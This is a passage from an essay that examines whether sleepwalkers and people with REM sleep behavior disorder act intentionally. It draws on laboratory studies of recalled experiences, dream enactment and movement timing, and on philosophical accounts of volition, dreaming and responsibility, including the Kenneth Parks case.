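*Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* (2024) reports the most careful attempt so far to avoid this delay. Cataldi and colleagues recorded 22 adults with disorders of arousal in Lausanne, 20 of whom had already taken part in their 2022 study. They followed the same procedure as Valomon and colleagues, with two sessions per patient. The second session followed 25 hours without sleep and included increasingly loud tones during deep sleep.

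Three experts watched the videos without seeing the brain recordings. They agreed that 75 of 102 possible episodes were parasomnia, 48 of them spontaneous and 27 set off by sounds. Most were short confusional arousals, and no patient left the bed. In the longer ones, patients searched through the sheets, gave a military salute, tried to catch imaginary objects, or talked and paused as if someone were answering.

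When an episode ended, the experimenter called the patient's name over an intercom and asked what they had been experiencing just before the call. Patients who described nothing had to say whether they had experienced something they could no longer recall, or nothing at all. In 57 interviews, patients recalled an experience after 32 episodes (56 percent), said after 14 (25 percent) that they had experienced something but could not say what, and reported no experience after 11 (19 percent).

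Of the 32 recalled experiences, 25 were scenes with some kind of story, often about an approaching danger. In one, the patient had to save ladybugs from dying. In another, the patient had to find their baby daughter, who had fallen off the bed. Others were more mundane, such as explaining to the experimenter how to fall asleep without making a sound. Five were isolated images, such as cookies or green pastures, and two were thoughts about taxes and bills.

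The experts also compared each report with the video. They saw a clear match in 15 of the 32 episodes (47 percent), a partial match in four, and no connection in 11. In the other two, the report was incompatible with what the patient had done. Some mismatches are unsurprising, because thinking about taxes, for example, doesn't imply any particular behavior. Others may have arisen because the patient described an earlier dream. Some of the matches may also be accidental, because the experts knew which report went with which video. A stricter test would have been to shuffle the reports and have the experts pair them with the episodes.

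Patients showed some sign of surprise, such as a sudden start or a puzzled look around, in 10 of the 11 episodes after which they reported no experience. They spoke in nine of these episodes and looked afraid in four. One man said he had only turned over in bed, but the video showed him sitting up with a frightened face. The 11 episodes lasted 19 seconds on average, compared with 37 seconds for episodes in which the behavior clearly matched the patient's report.

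Valomon and colleagues asked similar questions in 2026 and got somewhat lower figures. Their patients reported an experience after 47 percent of confusional arousals. The figure was 61 percent when the arousals included purposeful movements and 33 percent when they were simpler. Patients also reported an experience after 56 percent of the episodes in which they mostly talked. Both studies suggest that experience is more common in longer or more elaborate episodes.

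Valomon and colleagues also found much less fear than patients describe in interviews about their whole lives. Only three of the 36 experiences their patients reported were unpleasant, whereas three quarters of Siclari's patients said their experiences were often or always negative. Episodes may be milder in the laboratory. Frightening episodes are probably easier to remember years later, so lifetime interviews may also exaggerate how often sleepwalkers believe they are in danger.

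### Why forgetting does not show unconsciousness

Parks may have forgotten the drive because he was unconscious while driving, or because he was conscious in some confused way and the memory did not last, as Bayne suggested of the truck driver. We should expect amnesia in both cases, so it does little to show which is true.

Sleepwalkers probably often forget real experiences. Dream memories generally fade within minutes unless the dreamer wakes up and pays attention to them, and many sleepwalkers go straight back to sleep. After 14 episodes in Lausanne, patients had the impression of an experience but could not say what it was. They seem to have already lost part of the memory, and if the experimenter had waited until morning, some of them would probably have reported nothing. People who take certain sleeping drugs also do things they later cannot remember, because the drugs affect memory.

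The brain recordings support the distinction between forgetting an experience and having none. Cataldi and colleagues examined the last 20 seconds of sleep before the patients moved. Slow waves toward the back of the brain were weaker, and fast activity there stronger, when patients later reported an experience than when they reported none. The team had earlier found a similar pattern before healthy sleepers reported dreams. The same difference in slow waves, though statistically weaker, preceded episodes whose content patients had forgotten.

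Patients' ability to recall the content was linked to activity in other brain areas. Before episodes whose content they could recall, slow waves were weaker in a memory area deep in the right temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus. During those episodes, slow waves were also weaker in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that help people hold information in mind. So one part of a sleepwalker's brain may be awake enough to produce an experience while another is too deeply asleep to store it.

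The comparison of episodes with and without experience rests on only 11 episodes in seven patients, and scalp electrodes are not well suited to measuring a structure as deep as the hippocampus. But in one of Terzaghi's patients, electrodes inside the brain also showed that the hippocampus was asleep during a confusional arousal.

Research on other sleepers points to the same conclusion. *Evidence that non-dreamers do dream* (2015) describes people with RBD who never recalled a dream but behaved during REM sleep as if they were having one. Their behavior suggests that someone can dream for years and sincerely deny it. This inference assumes that such behavior reflects a dream, which a skeptic about sleepwalkers' experiences would not accept without argument.

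Parks's amnesia was apparently not complete. The published case report on him describes "patchy recall for isolated events," according to the review by Castelnovo and colleagues. These fragments make it harder to treat his forgetting as proof that he was conscious of nothing, though they don't show that he was conscious throughout the drive.

### Why a report does not prove an experience

People also sometimes report experiences they did not have. A patient who wakes with a racing heart may sincerely invent a frightening scene to explain it, just as the patient at the wardrobe may have invented the fox. Psychologists call this confabulation. Even the vague impression of having dreamed could arise this way, since most people assume they dream at night and the experimenter has just asked about it.

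The review *What about dreams?* explains that researchers who set out to study dreaming actually study dream recall. They can shorten the delay between an experience and the report of it, as Cataldi and colleagues did, but they cannot remove it.

Two findings make it unlikely that the Lausanne patients invented everything. Their reports fairly often matched what they had been doing, although a patient who noticed their own posture on waking could have built a story around it. The difference in brain activity is harder to explain as invention because it came before the patient moved, when there was nothing yet to invent a story about. The simpler explanation is that the activity reflects an experience, especially since it resembles the activity that precedes reports of ordinary dreams, though people whose brains are closer to waking at that point may also be better at inventing stories a minute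 later.

The 19 percent figure for episodes without experience may be too high, because some patients probably forgot that they had experienced anything at all. It may also be too low, because the researchers could not interview patients who fell back to sleep too quickly to answer, and those patients may have been the most deeply asleep. Adults seem to have some experience during many of these short episodes, probably most, and none during others, but no study supports a precise proportion.

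### Experience and the three views

Moore and Bayne argued that sleepwalkers never act, on the grounds that sleepwalkers are unconscious. But most of the patients in Lausanne seem to have experienced something, so this argument can rule out action in only some episodes.

However, an experience that has nothing to do with the movement, such as a thought about taxes during a head turn, is not a volition in Bayne's sense. The behavior clearly matched a recalled experience in 15 of the 57 episodes with interviews, or about a quarter. Some of the forgotten experiences may have matched too, but researchers can't compare them with the video. So Bayne could accept nearly all of these results and still deny that most of the patients willed what they did.

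Episodes in which the behavior matches a dream are the best evidence for the view that sleepwalkers act intentionally. New mothers often report dreaming that their baby is in danger, and sit up and search the bed. Castelnovo and colleagues think these episodes are probably confusional arousals. If such a mother searches the sheets because she believes her baby is under them and wants to get the baby out, the argument from dream-supplied beliefs applies directly to her, and she is acting for a reason.

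That argument requires the belief to cause the search, and a match between the two does not show that it did. Patients sat up startled in much the same way whether or not they reported an experience, so a dream is not needed to start an episode. Cataldi and colleagues suggest that the sudden arousal may come first, and that the patient then interprets it as a sign of danger and imagines a scene to fit. Of 18 reports that followed a tone, only two contained anything that might have been the tone, yet many involved some threat. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Study shows that adults have dreamlike thoughts during sleepwalking and sleep terrors* mentions a similar idea from the researchers behind the 2009 interviews. They thought a scene might be the end of a longer, forgotten dream or something the mind produces around the moment of arousal.

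If the scene comes second, it cannot be why the mother sat up, but it could still be why she then searched the sheets. An episode might begin as something that happens to her and, within a few seconds, become something she does. The matching episodes lasted longer on average, which fits this idea, but that could also be because a longer video gives the experts more behavior to match with a report.

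These findings are less of a problem for Levy's account of Parks than for the arguments of Moore and Bayne, because Levy is concerned with what information a person can use. A dream-like experience does not make a person aware of what they are really doing. The mother who searches the sheets is aware that she is looking for her baby, but not that the baby is safe in a cot across the room. If Parks had been dreaming about an intruder, he would have been conscious but still unaware that he was attacking his wife's parents.

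Some patients seem to know more than this. In the study by Valomon and colleagues, participants reported an experience after 36 episodes, and for 15 of these they said they had been aware of their behavior. But they answered the questionnaire after waking up, and a person can know that they sat up and spoke without understanding why or realizing at the time that there was no need to.

The results more directly support the idea that sleepwalkers pursue goals without intending anything. About a third of Siclari's patients said they frequently or always came to in the middle of an activity, or while screaming, with no intention in mind. In a study of sexsomnia, one man woke up during sex and noticed he was wearing a condom he didn't remember putting on. An action script could explain this, since the steps are familiar.

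But people can forget intentions as easily as dreams, so the man may have known what he was doing when he reached for the condom and lost the memory moments later. Oudiette's team ran into the same problem in 2011, when they taught 19 patients a sequence of arm movements during the day and watched for it at night. One patient sat in bed and raised both arms as if to press the buttons used in the task. The patient afterwards felt they had been dreaming but could not say about what, so the movement may have been more than the automatic routine it looked like.

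The same person can recall an experience after one episode and report none after another. In Lausanne, 14 patients recalled an experience after at least one episode, and seven reported no experience after at least one. Only 18 patients had any episodes that the experts agreed on, so at least three must have given both answers, in some cases perhaps on the same night.

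## Acting out dreams in REM sleep behavior disorder

The sleepwalkers in Lausanne only sometimes recalled an experience that matched what they did. Patients with REM sleep behavior disorder (RBD) often complain of such a match. Many men with RBD dream that they are defending their wives against an attacker, and wake to find that they have been hitting their wives. RBD is therefore the best place to look for people whose bodies carry out an intention formed in a dream. But the dream might not cause the movement, and a dreamed intention might not be a real one.

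### How the paralysis of REM sleep fails

In ordinary REM sleep, cells in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, excite other cells lower in the brainstem and in the spinal cord. Those cells release chemicals that inhibit the motor neurons, which make muscles contract, so a command to move has to be much stronger than usual to have any effect. *REM Sleep at its Core* explains that healthy sleepers' muscles still twitch because of short bursts of glutamate, an excitatory chemical. The eyes can move freely because they have a separate nerve supply.

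In RBD the inhibition is weak or comes and goes, probably because this circuit is damaged. Alpin, Jovanoski and colleagues (2026), in *Pathophysiology of REM sleep behaviour disorder*, describe a 51-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis who suddenly developed RBD when a large patch of damage appeared in her pons. More often the cause seems to be a degenerative disease in its early stage. Up to 90 percent of people with RBD eventually develop Parkinson's disease or a related illness.

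Losing the paralysis is not enough to make someone act out a dream, since some people lose much of it and never do. Schenck and Mahowald (2002), in *REM Sleep Behavior Disorder*, infer from experiments on cats that damage to the brainstem must also release circuits there that generate patterns of movement, which the brain normally holds in check during sleep. In 1965 the French researchers Jouvet and Delorme destroyed a small area of the pons in 35 cats, which then moved about during REM sleep as if they were hallucinating. Schenck and Mahowald explain that in later experiments the cats' behavior depended on the place and size of the damage, with some cats only twitching and others searching, stalking imaginary prey or walking.

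Unlike sleepwalkers, people with RBD usually keep their eyes closed, attend to the dream and, according to *Awake or Sleeping?*, are unaware of what is around the bed. They tend to wake when their feet hit the floor or soon afterwards, according to Popat and Winslade's *While You Were Sleepwalking* (2015). People with RBD come round quickly, without much confusion, and often remember a dream. Popat and Winslade think Kenneth Parks was sleepwalking and did not have RBD, because his episode was long, he was still confused at the police station and he remembered no dream.

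Healthy people sometimes act out dreams too, but usually while they are waking up. *A Neurologist's Guide to REM Sleep Behavior Disorder* explains that people with RBD stay in REM sleep during and immediately after most episodes. This makes it less likely that the behavior is a half-awake reaction to a dream that has ended.

### Matching movements to dreams

Carlos Schenck and his colleagues identified RBD in 1986, in a report on five patients aged 60 to 72. One patient called his condition "physically moving dreams." Overnight recordings showed that the behavior arose in REM sleep, but the evidence that it matched dreams came largely from the patients' own accounts. Schenck and Mahowald report that in later, larger studies, 87 percent of their own 96 patients acted out dreams, as did 93 percent of 93 patients at the Mayo Clinic and 64 percent of 52 patients in Strasbourg.

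These percentages don't measure how often a given movement matches a given dream. Patients are more likely to remember a dream that explains a bruise than one that doesn't. Doctors may also have excluded people whose movements bore no relation to their dreams, because the minimal diagnostic criteria published in 1990 required movement "associated with dream mentation."

In *Can observers link dream content to behaviours in rapid eye movement sleep*, Valli, Frauscher and colleagues (2012) used a stricter test. They recorded six patients with parkinsonism and RBD over 23 nights and woke them ten minutes into every REM period except the first of each night. The 35 awakenings produced 17 episodes in which the patient had moved and could recall a dream. Seven judges watched a video of each episode and tried to pick the matching dream report from four. They were right 39.5 percent of the time,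 compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The seven judges each made a choice for all 17 episodes and got about 47 of the 119 choices right, when guessing would have given them about 30. If a judge either recognized the dream or guessed blindly, they recognized it only about one time in five. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending mainly on how clear the dream report was and how specific the movements were. The low average suggests that the striking matches in case reports are not typical of what patients do on an ordinary night. It does not show that most movements had nothing to do with the dream, because a movement such as a jerk of the arm fits many dreams. The study was a small pilot, and its six patients cannot represent everyone with RBD.

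Researchers can also look for a match by comparing what different parts of the body are doing. Isabelle Arnulf's team in Paris had filmed an ex-smoker who dreamed of putting out a cigarette in an ashtray and mimed it with his hand and head. Scientific American's *Night sight* reports that this made the researchers wonder whether his eyes were following his hand. In a study published in 2010, they recorded 56 patients with RBD for one or two nights. *On Moving the Eyes to Flag Lucid Dreaming* reports that when rapid eye movements accompanied a goal-oriented behavior, such as climbing an invisible ladder, they fitted the action in 90 percent of cases. Chance would have produced a match half the time even if the eyes could have moved only left or right.

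The 90 percent figure applies to a small part of what the patients did. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2012) points out that 80 percent of the eye movements occurred without any action, and that the study found only 19 distinct behaviors. Two older studies of people without RBD compared eye movements with reported dreams and found agreement in only 9 to 32 percent of cases.

More importantly, the Paris study compared eye movements with hand movements, not with the dream. If the eyes and hands move together, something must be coordinating them. It could be a dreamed scene with an ashtray on the right, or a circuit that turns the eyes and arm in the same direction whatever the person is dreaming. Another study of RBD, *Eye movement patterns correlate with overt emotional behaviours in rapid eye movement* (2022), has a similar limitation. It divided recordings of 20 patients into three-second intervals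 and compared eye movements with facial expressions, speech and gestures. Three seconds is long enough for a dream to produce a movement or for a movement to change a dream.

### Whether the dream or the movement comes first

Most researchers have assumed that the cortex generates a dream and sends out matching commands, and that these commands reach the muscles in RBD because the brainstem no longer blocks them. Blumberg and Plumeau (2016), in *A new view of "dream enactment" in REM sleep behavior disorder*, argue that the order may often be reversed. The brainstem moves a limb, the brain receives sensations from the limb, and the dream incorporates them. For example, a man's arm might jerk, and the feeling of it swinging might lead him to dream that he is punching somebody.

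Animal research supports the first step. *Local Aspects of Avian Non-REM and REM Sleep* reviews experiments in which cats and week-old rats kept twitching in REM sleep after researchers disconnected the motor cortex from the brainstem. In young rats with intact brains, motor cortex activity came after the twitches. Blumberg and Plumeau add that electrically stimulating parts of the brainstem makes rats and monkeys attack or defend themselves in ways that look much like RBD. Even a coordinated movement such as a punch therefore need not start in the cortex.

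The same review argues that people also dream in NREM sleep, when their muscles are not paralyzed, but do not act out those dreams. This is true of most sleepers, but some people with disorders of arousal do seem to act out dreams, like the mothers who search the bed for a baby. A twitch may not need the cortex, but some people with RBD sing or give long speeches, and it is hard to see how the brainstem could compose a speech. Blumberg and Plumeau can accept this, because they deny only that the motor cortex is mainly responsible for *all* the movements.

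There is good evidence that a dream can move the body, at least when the dream is lucid, meaning that the sleeper knows it is a dream. Lucid dreamers can signal to researchers by moving their eyes on purpose. *Dream engineering* describes studies in which lucid dreamers moved a hand in the dream. The part of the cortex that controls that hand became active, and the forearm muscles twitched. But people with RBD usually don't know that they are dreaming, so their dreams may not control their movements in the same way.

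Some evidence also suggests that the body can shape a dream. Some of Schenck and Mahowald's patients would be acting out a dream when they suddenly dreamed that they were stuck in mud or trapped in deep snow. Schenck and Mahowald think that the paralysis had returned and the dream had changed to fit it.

Most of Schenck and Mahowald's patients said that their dreams had become more violent when the disorder began. Clonazepam, a sedative that reduces bursts of muscle activity, usually calmed both the dreams and the movements. Either change may have caused the other, or, as Schenck and Mahowald suggest, a single source in the brain may drive both the dreams and the movements.

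Timing could help separate these explanations. When awake people look around deliberately, a slow electrical potential builds up over the scalp for about 600 milliseconds before their eyes move, much like the readiness potential in Libet's experiments. Ogawa, Nittono and Hori (2005), in *Brain Potentials Before and After Rapid Eye Movements*, looked for this potential in 15 healthy students and found it before eye movements when the students were awake, but not during REM sleep. The visual areas of the brain responded after the eyes moved in both conditions. Ogawa and colleagues suggest that eye movements may trigger dream images, which fits the idea that movement comes first.

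Their study measured eye movements in healthy people, though, and punches in RBD may arise differently. The absence of a readiness potential is also weak evidence that nobody willed the movement, given the doubts about whether the potential has anything to do with willing. Awake people make many quick, unprepared movements in response to what they see, and dreamers might too.

A more direct test would simultaneously record activity in the motor cortex, activity in the muscles and the brain's response to touch and movement in people with RBD. If the dream comes first, activity in the motor cortex should build up before the arm moves. If the movement comes first, the muscle should contract without that build-up, and the cortex should then respond to the sensation. Even a clear build-up would not prove that the dream caused the punch, because both could result from an earlier event in the brain.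 Researchers would also have to change one and see whether the other followed. They could gently move a sleeper's arm and see whether the movement appeared in the dream, or play a sound that might enter the dream as a threat and see whether the sleeper struck out. Even then, they would depend on reports after waking, which can't date an event in a dream to a fraction of a second.

Recent work has not settled the matter. Alpin and colleagues cite EEG studies in which the motor cortex of people with RBD showed abnormal activity in REM sleep that resembled its activity during voluntary movement, as we would expect if dreamed intentions were reaching the muscles. But they say it is unclear whether this activity is a primary part of the disorder or only a consequence of the brainstem's failure to inhibit movement. They also note that people with Parkinson's disease, who move slowly when awake,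 often move fairly normally while acting out dreams. The commands to move may therefore reach the muscles by an unusual route, though this does not show where they begin. *Differential motor signatures in isolated and narcolepsy-related REM sleep behaviour disorder*, published in January 2026, treats the movements as structured simulations of defensive actions but describes the mechanism as unresolved.

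Both accounts could be true of a single episode. Schenck and Mahowald filmed an older man who threw 12 punches while dreaming that he was fighting an attacker. The first punch might have begun as a jerk of the arm that his brain built the dream around, and he might then have thrown the other 11 because of the dream. Cataldi and colleagues suggested something similar about sleepwalkers.

### Whom the dreamer intends to hit

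Suppose a man dreams that an intruder is attacking his wife. He punches the intruder in the dream, and his fist hits his wife, lying next to him. What he intended depends partly on what kinds of mental states occur in dreams. *Moral Responsibility While Dreaming* (Cowan 2023) compares several theories. According to what Cowan calls the orthodox theory, people have real beliefs, desires and intentions in dreams, of the same kinds as in waking life. Ernest Sosa and Jonathan Ichikawa defend the imagination theory, according to which dreaming is roughly a form of imagining. Pluralists think the orthodox theory is true of some dreams but not others.

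If the orthodox theory is true of this dream, the man really intends to hit an intruder, but there is no actual person whom he intends to hit. If he were awake and mistook his wife for an intruder when he saw her moving in the dark, he would think "I'll hit that person," and that person would be her. But the sleeping man's eyes are closed, and his wife plays no part in causing the figure he sees, so his thought is not about her or anyone else.

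He therefore hits his wife by accident, as a man practicing punches with his eyes shut might hit someone who had walked up to him. He still throws a punch intentionally, because "throwing a punch" is a true description of what he does and he means to do it. The woman with the axe, however, may have seen her daughter and taken her for a soldier, in which case her intention was about a real person. Something similar could happen in RBD if the wife grabbed her husband's arm and he felt it as the intruder's grip. He would then intend to hit whoever was holding him, and that would be his wife.

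RBD is in one way a worse example of intentional action than sleepwalking. A sleepwalking mother who searches the sheets for her baby is wrong about the baby, but the sheets are really there, and she can pull them aside if they are in the way. A man with RBD may shape his punch to fit the dream, but he aims it at an opponent who exists only in the dream.

One might object that disease lets the punch happen, so the intention doesn't cause it in the right way. But while the route from wish to movement is abnormal in the case of the waiter whose tray slipped, in RBD the disease may only remove a barrier, after which the intention moves the arm much as it would if the man were awake. This reply depends on the commands taking something like the usual route, which the findings on Parkinson's disease make less certain.

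According to the imagination theory, the man has no real intention, not even to throw a punch. Sosa distinguishes what happens in a dream from what is true of the person dreaming it. Someone who pesters their mother in a dream may actually be snoring in bed. In the same way, the man may decide in the dream to fight without deciding anything in reality. His fist moves because imagining a punch activates some of the machinery for throwing one, so he is like the person in the cinema who ducks when a spear flies toward the camera.

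The philosopher Melanie Rosen treats RBD as evidence against this passive picture of dreaming. She argues that our bodies would carry out our dreamed movements if paralysis did not prevent them, so dreamers plausibly perform virtual actions. Cowan builds on this by comparing the figure a person identifies with in a dream to a video game avatar, which the dreamer controls through real intentions. He acknowledges that this assumes ordinary dreamers are relevantly like people with RBD. That assumption is questionable, since Schenck and Mahowald found that the dreams patients act out differ from their usual ones. The argument also assumes that the dream causes the movement, which Blumberg and Plumeau dispute.

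Even if the dream does cause the movement, an imagined intention might also be able to send commands to the muscles, so Rosen's argument alone cannot refute the imagination theory. But the comparison with the cinema is as weak for the man who threw 12 punches as it was for the woman with the axe. If his dreamed decision to fight arose from what he seemed to see and from his wish to survive, and kept his arms moving until the fight ended, it did most of what an intention does.

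Whether that makes it an intention depends on how we classify mental states. Cowan points out that if we classify them by their causes and effects inside the person, dreamed and waking intentions could be of the same kind. This is less clear if we also consider their connections with the outside world, because an intention to hit an intruder normally depends on seeing or hearing one.

If Blumberg and Plumeau are right about a particular punch, however, it is not intentional on either theory of dreaming. The arm moves first, and the man then dreams that he meant to move it. On waking he may sincerely say that he decided to hit the intruder, but he would be wrong about why his arm moved. The punch would be no more his action than a kick set off by a tap on the knee. It would not be his action on Bayne's account of volition either, because his experience of willing comes too late to start the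 movement.

Bayne's argument against *unconscious* volition, on the other hand, does not rule out real volitions in RBD, since people who are dreaming are conscious. He might still doubt that the punch belongs to the man as a person, because the man cannot use his knowledge that he is in bed next to his wife. Cowan suggests that dreamers have not lost beliefs like this one but only fail to access them. And unlike the movements of an anarchic hand, the punch serves what the man wants at that moment. He sees a threat, fears for his wife and fights. (Whether he would be to blame for it is another matter.)

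Many episodes are too simple for any of this to apply. *Differentiating Oneiric Stupor in Agrypnia Excitata From Dreaming Disorders* reports that the most common movements in RBD are single or repeated twitches, which can look just like a startle. It would be rash to infer an intention from a twitch, even if the person woke up and described a fight.

The ex-smoker is a better candidate for intentional action than most of the men who throw punches. Stubbing out a cigarette is not one of the defensive or aggressive behaviors that researchers have produced by stimulating an animal's brainstem. He had to learn it, and he probably did it thousands of times while awake. With that much practice, it may well be one of Levy's action scripts, which might have run in his sleep without his intending anything. But if he moved his hand because he wanted to put out the cigarette he was dreaming of, he moved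 it intentionally, even though there was no cigarette.

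## Whether sleepwalkers can adjust to circumstances and respond to reasons

Sleepwalkers have their eyes open and move among real furniture, stairs and relatives, so what they do can go wrong, and they can correct it or fail to. The ex-smoker who stubbed out a cigarette in his sleep, by contrast, had no real ashtray to miss. How well sleepwalkers adjust to their surroundings matters to the dispute about intention. A seizure doesn't adjust to anything around the person, and a learned routine adjusts to a few things. Someone who acts for a reason can usually adjust to many more, including things they have never dealt with before.

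### Three grades of flexibility

Suppose a woman gets up at night to fetch milk from the fridge. She might adjust to circumstances in three ways:

- She corrects a movement. Her hand starts toward the wrong side of the door and shifts to the handle.
- She changes the means. A child lock holds the door shut, so she finds a pair of scissors and cuts the strap.
- She drops the goal because of a reason against it. She remembers that the baby needs the last of the milk for breakfast, and goes back to bed.

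A process inside her can correct the movement without using the rest of what she knows, as when your hand follows a moving target before you notice that the target has moved. To change the means, she has to keep the goal while giving up the movements that normally achieve it. To drop the goal because of the baby, she has to connect the goal with something else she cares about. Bayne's "central coordinating agency" is the capacity to make such connections.

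If she went back to bed without the milk, she might have made the connection, but she might also have forgotten about the milk or sunk back into deeper sleep. She dropped the goal for a reason only if she would have carried on had there been plenty of milk. To find out whether a sleepwalker can drop a goal for a reason, we need to know what she would have done in other circumstances as well as what she did.

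### Fischer and Ravizza on responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base their theory of moral responsibility on what-if questions like this one. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) summarize the theory in *A Problem for Guidance Control* before criticizing it. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people have the control over an action that responsibility requires if the action comes from their own reasons-responsive "mechanism," roughly the process that produces it. The process must be receptive, so that the person can recognize reasons for and against the action, and reactive, so that the person can choose and act on those reasons.

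Todd and Tognazzini illustrate receptivity with a concert ticket that you buy for $50. If the ticket had cost $5 million, you would presumably have seen the price as a good reason not to buy it. But if you would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, your grasp of reasons would be so erratic that you might not be responsible even for buying the $50 ticket. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the reasons a person would recognize form an understandable pattern, and that some of them be moral reasons. For reactivity, they require only one possible situation in which the person sees a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise because of it. They think a process that can react to one reason can react to any, but many of their critics disagree.

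The test is demanding for sleepwalkers because the process has to stay the same in all these imagined situations. Kenneth Parks would surely have put down the knife if he had woken up during the attack. But waking up would have replaced the process that was moving him with another one, so we can't use that case to judge the original process. We have to ask which reasons he would have recognized while still in the same state.

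A sleepwalker who fails the test may still have acted intentionally. A man with a severe phobia of spiders may run from a harmless one no matter what anyone tells him, but he still runs intentionally, to get away. Passing the test would be more informative, because it is hard to see how someone could give up a plan for a moral reason without having had a plan.

### Obstacles and learned movements

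Sleepwalkers sometimes hurt themselves, although many people believe that something protects them. *Somnambulism*, a study of emergency admissions after sleepwalking, describes people who wake to find overturned furniture or flowerpots, or scratches and wounds on their bodies. Sleep Review's *Broken Dreams* reports that sleepwalkers may respond to their surroundings and resist restraint, but also that some walk into glass doors. However, hospitals treat only the sleepwalkers who get hurt. Nobody knows how often a sleepwalker steps around a chair, because doing so leaves no trace.

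Awake people correct their steps without noticing. In *Distinct locomotor control and awareness in awake sleepwalkers*, Kannape, Perrig and colleagues (2017) tested 11 sleepwalkers and 11 other people of similar age during the day. A life-size virtual body on a screen copied each participant's movements, and the participant had to walk it into a target less than two meters away. On some trials the computer turned the virtual body's path 5 to 30 degrees to the left or right. Participants then said whether the movement on the screen matched their own. When the path was off by only 5 degrees, both groups corrected for more than 3 degrees of it, although they reported a mismatch on fewer than one trial in six.

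The groups differed only when the participants also had to count backwards in sevens. The non-sleepwalkers slowed from 0.68 to 0.59 meters per second, while the sleepwalkers kept almost the same speed. The sleepwalkers also became better at noticing that the path was wrong. While counting, they detected a deviation of 10.5 degrees half the time, compared with 16.5 degrees for the others. Kannape and colleagues conclude that walking is more automatic in sleepwalkers, and that this resembles what happens during their episodes.

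The results on speed support the idea that sleepwalkers need less attention to walk, which would help to explain how they can walk while partly asleep. The results on awareness are harder to interpret, because counting also made sleepwalkers more likely to reject movements that were their own, from 7 percent of undistorted trials to 16 percent. They may partly have become more willing to say that something was wrong. The experiment was also small, and its participants were awake, so it cannot show how a sleepwalker would respond to an obstacle such as a chair while sleepwalking.

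Laboratory recordings show little about how sleepwalkers deal with obstacles, because the patients rarely leave the bed, but they do show what some patients do with their hands. The patient who seemed to press invisible buttons took part in an experiment described in *Evidence for the Re-Enactment of a Recently Learned Behavior during Sleepwalking* (Oudiette, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2011). In it, 19 sleepwalkers, 20 people with RBD and 18 healthy people sat in front of four colored buttons about 50 cm apart and hit the one that matched the color on a screen, using the left hand for two colors and the right for the other two. The colors usually followed the same eight-item sequence, though nobody told the participants this. Each participant had made 720 presses by bedtime.

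Only one of the 19 sleepwalkers, and none of the people with RBD, did anything at night that clearly resembled the task. On the second night, she startled in deep NREM sleep, stood up and lay down again. She raised her arms, waited, and pressed down with her right hand, her left and her right again. Eleven judges who did not know the aim of the study compared 113 video clips of sleepwalking with a film of someone performing the sequence in bed while awake. They gave this clip an average of 7.2 out of 10 for resemblance and no other clip more than 5.

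Three presses are not much to identify a sequence by, especially since right-left-right occurs twice in the order the participants learned. But the judges also gave higher scores to sleepwalkers who had trained on the task than to those who had not, and the difference remained when Oudiette and colleagues left out the best clip. Training probably affects what some people do in their sleep on the following nights.

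This supports Levy's claim that learned scripts can run during sleepwalking, and suggests that they need even less prompting than he supposed, since the patient had no screen or buttons in front of her. It also shows how inflexible such behavior can be. Someone correcting her movements toward a goal would have felt that her hands were touching nothing. Unless the patient was dreaming of the buttons, she was not pursuing a goal.

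The other sleepwalkers in the experiment mostly startled, looked around, spoke, raised their heads or touched the bedside table, for about a minute a night. Touching a table takes some control of the arm but no change of plan. Similarly, some of the patients in Lausanne talked and then paused as if someone were answering, but this was not conversation, because nothing another person said affected what they said next.

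### Violence after touch or closeness

A relative standing in the doorway is another obstacle, which a sleepwalker could adjust to by going around her or asking her to move. In 2007 Mark Pressman, an American sleep specialist, reviewed 32 published medical and legal cases in which someone became violent during a disorder of arousal. Another person had provoked the sleeper or was close by in all of the confusional arousals, 81 percent of the sleep terrors and between 40 and 90 percent of the sleepwalking cases, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *New study in the journal Sleep finds that violent behavior that occurs during disorders of arousal is provoked*. The provocation was often slight and the reaction far out of proportion to it.

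Pressman found that the violence usually began differently in each disorder. Sleepwalkers were already up when they met someone, typically a family member who approached or touched them. People with confusional arousals were often still in bed, and someone was trying to wake or restrain them. People having a sleep terror seemed to react to a frightening image and attacked whoever was near.

The figures for closeness are weak evidence that closeness causes violence, since an attacker has to be near someone to strangle them. Pressman would have needed to compare these cases with episodes in which someone stood nearby and came to no harm. Such episodes must be very common, because he stresses that the overwhelming majority of episodes involve no aggression, but medical journals and law reports seldom record them. The claim about touch is more convincing because it fits the usual advice to families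 not to grab a sleepwalker. Even so, the review *Violent and Complex Behaviors and Non-Restorative Sleep* describes the factors that promote violence in adults as still debated.

Reacting to touch shows that sleepwalkers are sensitive to what is happening around them, but not that they can find another way to reach a goal. If a man is heading for the front door and his wife grabs his arm, he may push her aside as a new means of getting there. But if he keeps hitting her after she lets go, the blows don't help him reach the door. The exaggerated reactions in Pressman's cases look more like the continued hitting. They also fit Levy and Bayne's suggestion that an interrupted sleepwalker becomes confused instead of regaining conscious control.

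Some obstacles wake sleepwalkers up. *Awake or Sleeping?* retells a story from the ancient physician Galen, who said he walked in his sleep for a whole night and woke only when he stumbled over a stone. If obstacles usually wake sleepwalkers, there are few chances to see whether they could have found a way around while still asleep.

### Parks on the road and in the house

Parks's drive is the most impressive example of flexibility in the literature, but nobody observed it. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci write that "we must assume" he overtook other cars, and they think he probably avoided obstacles. They infer this from his arrival. About three hours passed between his falling asleep and reaching the police station, which leaves time for wrong turns and long stops. He may also have run every red light on nearly empty roads.

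We are also inferring that he was asleep. *Homicidal Somnambulism* (Broughton et al., 1994), the published report on the case, calls the sleepwalking "presumed." It considers whether he might instead have had an epileptic seizure, been in a dissociative state, had RBD or simply been awake, and concludes that sleepwalking was the most probable explanation. This is a problem for anyone who uses the drive to show what sleepwalkers can do, because the more flexible we think his driving was, the more reason we have to doubt that he was asleep for all of it.

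If Parks was asleep and did stop at the traffic lights, he would have corrected many movements while driving, and perhaps changed the means if something blocked his usual route. But in the house, he kept attacking Barbara Ann Woods even though she screamed loudly enough to wake her children upstairs, which gave him an overwhelming reason to stop. These facts are compatible because drivers learn to stop at red lights, while recognizing a scream as a reason to stop depends on knowing who is screaming and why. Caruso agrees with Levy that Parks lacked the flexible, reasons-responsive control that responsibility requires.

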